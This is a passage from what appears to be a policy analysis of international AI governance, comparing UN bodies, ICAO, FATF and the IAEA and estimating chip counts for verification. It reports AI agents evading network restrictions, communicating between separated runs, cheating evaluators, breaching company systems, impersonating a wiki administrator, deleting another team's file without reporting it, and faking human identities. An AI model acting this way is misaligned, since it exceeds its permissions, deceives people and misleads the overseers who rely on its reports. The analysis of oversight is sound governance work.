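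Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet at the Dialogue for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, to discuss AI governance and hear the Panel's report. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue's formal product is a summary by the co-chairs. In 2027 the co-chairs will also consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest the process comes to negotiation.

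Neither body has its own budget. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies. Donors' contributions must be public, which may spare the UN some of the suspicion that the nanotechnology council attracted. The General Assembly may also decide in its 2027–28 session whether the two bodies continue. A steward that has to raise money from the industry it studies, and may have to seek renewal after two years, is in a weak position to criticise companies or governments.

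### The brief on AI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It examines an incident involving AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

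The brief appeared two months after OpenAI confirmed its involvement, which is quick for any international body. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity instead of making recommendations. The Panel's release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), presents the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The more serious concern is that agents may pick up unintended aims from the way developers now train them, and then hide what they do.

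The brief also contains the best argument for central tracking, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. Aviation investigators learned long ago that one airline may see a fault once and think it a fluke, while an office that receives reports from fifty airlines sees it ten times.

Critics objected to the Panel's choice of subject as well as its analysis. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. On this view, the Panel treated a company's negligence as a puzzle about model behaviour and gave too little weight to legal liability, the obvious remedy. They also complain that the Panel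 reads agents' written notes as if they recorded the thoughts of a human-like mind, and that the Panel's workings are opaque.

Some of this criticism is about emphasis, since the Panel did name the security failures and discuss liability. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company can be careless with a system that is also badly trained. But the criticism identifies a real limit on any body that claims only to describe. Although the Panel recommended nothing, it influenced what governments would worry about by choosing this incident over, say, a welfare agency's faulty algorithm, and by treating it chiefly as a problem of control.

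The Panel also had to rely on what others disclosed. Its sources were the two companies' own accounts, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In this case there was plenty to read, partly because the victim was another company, which went public first. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident that stayed hidden for longer, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some of them posed as one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known for months before the story came out in September. Without legal access, a panel can't write a brief about such an incident until someone discloses it.

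### The International AI Safety Report

Like the Panel, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. It is the second full edition, published in February 2026, of a scientific report on general-purpose AI that countries commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts worked on it, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) each nominated a representative to advise them. Bengio (2026), who also chairs this report, took only technical feedback from the nominees, and the experts had full discretion over the content.

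| | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Member governments, now 195 | UN General Assembly | Countries at the Bletchley summit |
| Who settles the text | Authors, but governments approve the summary line by line | The 40 members | The chair and independent experts |
| Usual interval | Five to eight years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year, with short updates in between |

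Both AI bodies forgo government approval so they can work faster. The Safety Report has more experts and a narrower subject, while the Panel can claim a mandate from the whole UN membership and must also cover AI's benefits. If governments close one down, the other may continue. Having two protects against mistakes less than it appears to, because they share a chair and draw on much of the same research.

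### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can learn a good deal about models that are already on sale. For example, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 78 reports on individual models and 17 sets of tests, whose questions the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them.

One test measures reward hacking, which is cheating on a task by exploiting a flaw in its scoring or supervision. Gray Swan gave each of 20 models 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

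No developer had a reason to publish that comparison, and a buyer can use it immediately. The comparison also shows why a steward would have to track individual models as well as companies. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Small differences mean little because the measurements are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate was 4.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

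The tracker could not have revealed the Hugging Face breach, because the breach happened during OpenAI's internal training and testing, and Gray Swan tests only released models. OpenAI now has the model with the lowest cheating rate, which is good for its customers but is very little evidence of what its unreleased models do on its own servers. Outside tests also can't show what data a model was trained on, who is using it, or how it behaves with a particular customer's files and permissions. A model may also behave better when it can recognise that it is being tested.

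Gray Swan faces the funding problem that Marchant and Wallach described. It funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. That is no evidence of favouritism, and Gray Swan publishes its results in enough detail for others to check for it. But the questions are private, so outsiders can't fully repeat the tests and have to take some of the results on trust.

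Governments can test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models the institute tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. That figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks were different and the definition of cheating may have been too. A central body with no legal power could still help by getting testers to agree on common definitions. Testing also carries risks. Moody recounts that agents in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests invented human identities and used them to try to deceive people.

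People who use AI are another source of evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents, collected from public posts and sorted by an AI model, which rated 121 of them severe and 1,468 negligible. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they come from sites where programmers talk to one another, so a nurse or a benefits officer with a similar problem would probably not appear. The list also doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. It is useful mainly for leads, which somebody with access would have to follow up.

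### The four-country case without legal powers

In the four-country case, open weights help the tracker. The company in A has published its model, so Gray Swan or anyone else can test it without permission from A or B, where the data centre is. If the university in C has published its modified version, a tester can test both versions to see whether the modification made the model more likely to cheat or give dangerous help. For a closed model, only the company could make that comparison.

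A coordination committee could then bring the company, the university and the agency together. It might well find that each thought one of the others had checked the modified version. It could draft a simple code under which anyone who publishes a modified model names the original and describes the changes, and the university would have little reason to refuse. The UN Panel could write a brief on the case, if the agency was not military, and the Dialogue could discuss it the following July.

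All of this depends on someone hearing that something went wrong. The agency in D has the logs, knows which files and systems the model could reach, and may be the only party that knows what happened. If no law requires it to report, it could keep quiet out of embarrassment. The university's model would then stay online, and another agency could download it the next day.

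## Bodies that set standards and audit states

Unlike a panel of scientists, a government can order its agencies to report an incident. A steward could use that power indirectly by writing the rules, leaving each government to enforce them on its own companies and agencies, and checking whether it does. Two international bodies already work this way, one in aviation and one in banking.

### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

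In late 1944 delegates from 52 governments spent about a month in Chicago negotiating a convention on civil aviation. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The convention's annexes contain common standards on subjects from pilots' licences to runways.

ICAO's auditors examine the national authority responsible for inspecting airlines, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, rather than the airlines themselves. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP* explains that auditors look for eight "critical elements" of an oversight system, including aviation law, qualified inspectors and a procedure for fixing known safety problems. To treat every state alike, they use a standard list of questions based on ICAO's standards and guidance. A state's score is the percentage of applicable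 questions it answers satisfactorily.

Anyone can now compare a state's score with the world average in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, but audit results became public gradually. By mid-2008, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), every member had agreed to publish its choice of a comprehensive report or a one-page chart. Only the state itself and authorised officials of other states could read the unabridged version.

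ICAO cannot ground aircraft itself, so it relies on its members to enforce its standards. If the FAA decides that a country's oversight falls short of those standards, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) describes related policies in China and the European Union. A country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards. ICAO also helps countries that fail to meet them. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

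Flying has become far safer under this system. Trager and colleagues count 41 accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. ICAO's share of the credit is hard to determine because jet engines, radar and flight simulators spread during the same decades. The totals also depend on what counts as an accident. Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety* gives 95 accidents for 2024, or 2.56 per million departures, but describes that as fewer than in 2019.

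States are far from full compliance. Their average audit score was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. They did worst at resolving known safety issues, keeping enough qualified staff, and carrying out inspections. All three tasks begin after parliament has passed the aviation law, so a country can have sound regulations but too few inspectors to apply them.

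### How FATF's lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 without a treaty, and it cannot fine anyone. Even so, its network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). Assessors from other countries compare each jurisdiction's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations and separately judge whether the laws work. They base the second judgement on eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

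FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. FATF says those on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems by agreed deadlines, and it monitors their progress. The "black list" consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks other governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to have banks make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

FATF's grey list had 22 members after its June 2026 meeting, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026). On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. It kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

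Monaco had been on the FATF grey list since June 2024, with an action plan to complete. In June 2026 its reforms received preliminary approval, but assessors still had to visit to confirm that the changes were real (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). Monaco left the list four months later.

Banks impose the penalty for being listed. In October the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American banks to take FATF's position on the listed countries into account. A bank in New York may ask more questions about a transfer from a listed country, or decide that the customer isn't worth the trouble. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Listed countries often have other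 problems that put investors off, and no estimate can separate these out completely, but even half that loss would worry a finance minister.

It is much less clear whether the lists reduce money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Those figures measure countries' laws, and FATF's own 2022 review found that countries had improved their laws much more than their results.

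In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies find out who the real owner is, as they should under FATF's standards. They posed as consultants who wanted anonymous companies and emailed more than 3,700 of these firms around the world. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

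FATF has never grey-listed the United States. A listing hurts countries that depend on foreign banks, but it would be much harder to use against the United States because those banks need dollars.

### Two proposals for an International AI Organisation

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation at a conference in 2018 and developed the idea in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They wanted experts from several disciplines to draft a common framework before countries adopted incompatible rules. The organisation would begin with soft law, because governments join more readily when they give up little sovereignty, and guidelines are easier to correct than treaties. Stronger obligations could follow. At first, though, the organisation would have nothing comparable to the FAA's power to turn away aircraft.

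Trager and colleagues proposed a body with almost the same name, which would certify countries and rely on trade barriers. In their sketch, a certified country would need a regulator that licenses models trained with more than a set amount of compute (they suggest 10²⁴ operations), the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company would tell the regulator about its data, training procedure and hardware before training began. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A country too small to run all this could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but its own courts and officials would still impose any penalties.

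The organisation's auditors would check that the laws existed and that the regulator could enforce them. Suppose Brazil passes, and two years later the auditors discover that its regulator has been issuing licences without reading the test results. Brazil loses its certificate, and other members refuse its AI products and any goods whose supply chain includes Brazilian AI. A hospital in Lisbon can no longer buy diagnostic software from São Paulo, and a German manufacturer that built a Brazilian model into its machines has to replace the model before selling them in Japan. Members might also stop exporting AI chips to Brazil. Brazilian companies would presumably press their government to repair the regulator, and the proposal relies heavily on that pressure. A gentler middle stage, like FATF's grey list, could give Brazil an action plan and a deadline before it lost any market.

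### Would members enforce the trade ban?

Trade bans also cost the countries that impose them, so each member would prefer to leave that to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the ban a condition of certification. Every member would write it into domestic law, where it would apply by default unless politicians acted to change it. They admit that this makes the system harder to launch. The system could also unravel quickly, because if a few large markets left, others might follow.

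Some evidence supports relying on trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that treaties on trade and finance did best.

But aircraft are much easier to stop than software. An air traffic controller knows where a plane comes from, whereas a customs officer can't tell which AI model a machine contains by looking at it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is hard to control and that export rules would have to develop further. AI suppliers could keep records of the models they use, as certified forestry companies do for each log's journey because certified and uncertified wood look the same. A dishonest supplier could still rename a model, or train a new one on its outputs, and the records would appear to be in order.

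The countries that matter most to AI development would also be the hardest to punish. An aviation ban works when a small country needs access to a large market, but the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. If the United States failed an audit, a country that refused American AI would probably suffer more than the United States would. Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That could persuade those states to join, but it would also give them more say over the standards they have to meet.

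Auditing countries instead of companies protects confidentiality much better, because company secrets can stay with the home regulator. But the people who write the standards may need to know some of those secrets. If a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, a licensing threshold set as a number of training operations becomes far too lenient. The international body would need to know about the discovery to correct the threshold, but the company's government may not want to share it with foreign officials.

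Military systems would mostly fall outside the scheme, since Trager and colleagues limited it to civilian AI. National law often has the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers.

### What AI has in place of accident records

ICAO can draw on decades of crash investigations when it sets runway standards. Regulators also know how many flights land safely, so they can calculate an accident rate and see whether a new rule lowers it. Nobody has a comparable count of AI tasks that went well, and by the time investigators understand a model's failures, its developer has usually replaced the model.

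Countries also had a stronger reason to agree on standards for aviation than they have for AI. A pilot who flies from Lagos to London needs the same radio procedures and runway markings at both ends, so international flying would hardly be possible without common rules. A model in California can answer a question from Nairobi without the US and Kenyan governments agreeing on common rules.

AI companies have shared interests too, though weaker ones. They would rather pass one set of tests than many, but a weak common standard would save them as much paperwork as a strict one. They also have reason to fear each other's failures, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against the whole industry. Trager and colleagues note that this happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

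The quality of the standards matters because a certificate can mislead people. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common failures. In one, the holder displays the certificate without doing what it stands for, as some countries do with FATF's recommendations. In the other, the holder follows the rules, but the rules don't achieve their purpose. The second is a particular danger in AI, where researchers are still working out which tests predict how a model will behave in use. The paper recommends basing certificates on requirements that will last, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. An auditor can easily confirm that engineers took a course, but that is fairly weak evidence about the model they went on to build.

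### The network of AI institutes

The main intergovernmental effort to agree on tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

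Its members began with a pilot in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on three existing sets of questions. Singapore's AI safety institute reports that each team recorded settings such as the maximum length of answers and how much randomness it allowed in them. Such settings can change a score even when the model and the questions are the same.

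Two larger exercises followed in 2025, both led by Singapore, Japan and the UK. The first examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the second, which tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity problems. The United States had helped to run the pilot, but the department does not name it among the participants in the first 2025 exercise.

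In 2026 the Network turned to written guidance. Its members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which mentions no new joint test. Three institutes also published essays on open questions: Singapore's on how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it, Canada's on what testers should disclose, and France's on what to test first when money and time are short.

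The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is sensible and fairly basic. It tells testers to define what they want to measure and check that the questions measure it. When software grades the answers, people should check a sample of the grades. Testers should apply the same scoring criteria to every model, but they may need to word the questions differently, because a badly chosen prompt can hide a model's abilities. This advice about wording would be awkward for a certification body. Two competent testers could reach different results because one put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities, and a country's access to foreign markets might depend on which result the auditors accepted.

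The document is also narrow, covering automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. An auditor could use it to check how well a model answers science questions, but it would be little help in testing whether an agent will delete another team's file without reporting it. The Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

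Certification is still possible, because auditors could already check whether a country has a regulator with enough staff, whether developers have to report serious incidents, and whether anyone follows up the reports. ICAO asks aviation authorities much the same questions. For now, a certificate based on these checks would show that a government was supervising its developers, but not that their models were safe.

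### When the weights leave the certified countries

In the four-country case, suppose A, B and D hold certificates and C does not. The regulator in A licensed the company and reviewed its tests, and the regulator in B licensed the data centre. Both regulators could pass an audit with good scores.

Regulators have their best chance to prevent harm before the company publishes the weights. Trager and colleagues propose that regulators require security measures against unauthorised copying and some kinds of retraining. If applied strictly, this requirement would prevent the company from releasing an open-weight model. If A permits the release, the university in C can have the weights within hours. Modifying the model takes far less compute than training it, so the university may not need a large data centre. The same would be true of someone who stole the weights.

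The trade ban has little effect on C. The university gives its version away, so there is no sale to block, and C may have no AI industry that would lose foreign customers. Members could refuse to sell C advanced chips, but the university already has the chips it used.

That leaves D, whose law forbids AI from uncertified countries. D's regulator would first have to discover that the agency was using the university's version of the model, which may still carry the original company's name. The regulator would then have to act against another part of its own government, and if the agency is military, the rules probably don't apply. The international auditors could mark D down at their next visit, but by then the agency might have been using the model for years.

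## Inspection and the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency

An auditor can assess D's regulator by reading files in an office, but an inspector visits the site where the work happens and compares it with what the owner has declared. Most people who want the power to inspect AI work this way cite the IAEA, whose inspectors have visited nuclear plants for more than sixty years. Governments settled on the IAEA only after a much more ambitious plan failed.

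### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how the world might control atomic energy. Acheson gave the technical work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. One of the five was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Their findings, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March.

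The consultants thought inspection would fail as long as each country owned its own plants. The same plant could make reactor fuel or bomb material, so an inspector would have to guess the owner's intentions. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, but few good physicists would choose to make a career of policing other physicists.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority to own or lease the world's uranium mines and run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium in quantity. It would do its own research, which would attract good scientists. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as making isotopes for hospitals. The arrangement would have made violations much easier to recognise, because a country that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it said the plant was for.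 But the line between safe and dangerous work was less firm than the consultants hoped, because it depended partly on "denaturing" fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, and they were too optimistic about how well this would work.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept most of the report but added that violators would be certain to face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks, then discuss controls. He also proposed keeping the veto.

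On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not proceed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better negotiator could have saved the plan. Baruch's stand on the veto gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and may not have accepted any version. The order of steps was probably the harder problem. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Countries negotiating limits on AI would face a similar problem, since the leading country will want to see inspectors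 at work before it slows down, and the others will suspect that inspections are a way to keep them behind.

### What the IAEA can do

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, in which countries would keep their own plants and an international agency would help them use nuclear energy peacefully and check that they did not misuse the help. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957.

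A Board of Governors from 35 countries makes most of the agency's decisions. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the countries, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The leading nuclear states are therefore always on the Board.

At first the IAEA mostly inspected projects that it had helped with or that governments had asked it to inspect. Its reach grew with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and must sign a safeguards agreement covering all their nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the IAEA uses to detect the diversion of material to weapons. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their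 weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Safeguards resemble the audit of a warehouse. The plant's operator keeps records and the government reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors then count and weigh the items, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running. For each part of a plant, they work out how much material is missing:

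Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. To decide how much matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). For material that is nearly ready for a weapon, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

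In a very large plant, a small percentage error can be a large amount of plutonium. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error in measuring that much would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the accounts alone, so they also monitor the process continuously.

If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the IAEA's Director General, who takes it to the Board. The Board can declare the country in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. The IAEA can also withdraw its assistance and suspend a member's privileges. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and each of its five permanent members has a veto.

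### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked only what Iraq had declared, and found no declared uranium missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search almost anywhere in Iraq. They discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had previously had no right to enter. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away.

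The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. It requires them to report on uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past enrichment. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

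Inspectors have also done well where a government wanted them to succeed. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. The IAEA went through years of operating records to check that the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium.

North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992, and their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When it refused them access to two waste sites, the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy early, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing North Korea to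 stop.

### Access to Iran in late 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, in a campaign the United States later joined. According to a confidential IAEA report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

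Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of such material within a month, but it has been unable to check this stock for about seventeen months.

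The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) adds that nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied at the November meeting that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring meant blaming the victim. Whoever is right about the law, a government asked to declare its largest data centres will remember that some of Iran's declared sites were later bombed.

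### Who wants an IAEA for AI

In May 2023, three OpenAI cofounders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, with authority over any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. The cofounders wanted it to concentrate on existential risks and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. It would therefore be a safety inspectorate, doing only a small part of an ethics steward's job.

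When Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in June 2023, he said that only member states could create it. By late 2026, in the last months of his term, his proposals specified fewer powers. In September he warned that isolated voluntary pauses nobody could verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because somebody held their makers to account. He called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation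 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)), but did not ask for inspectors.

One candidate to succeed him, the Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat Ivonne A-Baki, goes further and wants AI treated like nuclear weapons themselves, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In Lrytas' fuller account, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she urges the United States and China to cooperate but proposes no agency or powers. Her comparison is less strict than it sounds, because no international body inspects the warheads of nuclear-armed countries.

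The largest group of governments to raise the idea signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president started it, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). The version from the President of the Republic of Finland (2026), dated 21 September, lists signatories from 20 countries, and the version the Dutch government published the next day lists signatories from 21.

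The text calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of capability. The text does not specify how the institution would enable verification, which could range from publishing a manual for national regulators to sending inspectors into data centres. It does not mention penalties. Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

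Britain, France and Japan did sign the next agreement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. The signatories were nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format. They agreed only to explore whether a new "cooperation mechanism" would help with incidents. The declaration contains useful promises, but national authorities would handle oversight, and no international inspector would check on them.

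The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, demands an international agreement on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent supporters include a former head of the body that inspects chemical weapons. Governments have not produced an agreement, with a few weeks left before the deadline.

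### Chips as the countable material

Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do partly because a bomb needs a known minimum of a material that is very hard to make. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips used for frontier training, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. In that respect, chips should be easier to track than uranium, which many countries mine.

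An inspector would first want to know how many chips a frontier training run needs. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, but does useful work 40% of the time because it often waits for data.

- Each chip completes 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or 4 × 10¹⁴, useful operations a second.
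- A run of 90 days lasts 7,776,000 seconds, so each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.
- Dividing 10²⁶ by 3.1 × 10²¹ gives about 32,000 chips.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows.

| Assumptions | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,000 |
| The same run in 180 days | 16,000 |
| The same run in 90 days, on chips four times as fast | 8,000 |
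| 10²⁵ operations in 90 days | 3,200 |

At H100 prices of around $30,000 each, 32,000 chips would cost nearly a billion dollars. That is far too many to buy unnoticed in one order, but it is a small share of the world's supply. If an international register of five million chips could not account for 1% of them, the missing 50,000 would be more than enough for a frontier training run. This is the same problem as at Rokkasho, except that the missing chips might be broken, smuggled, or in a warehouse that had not updated its records.

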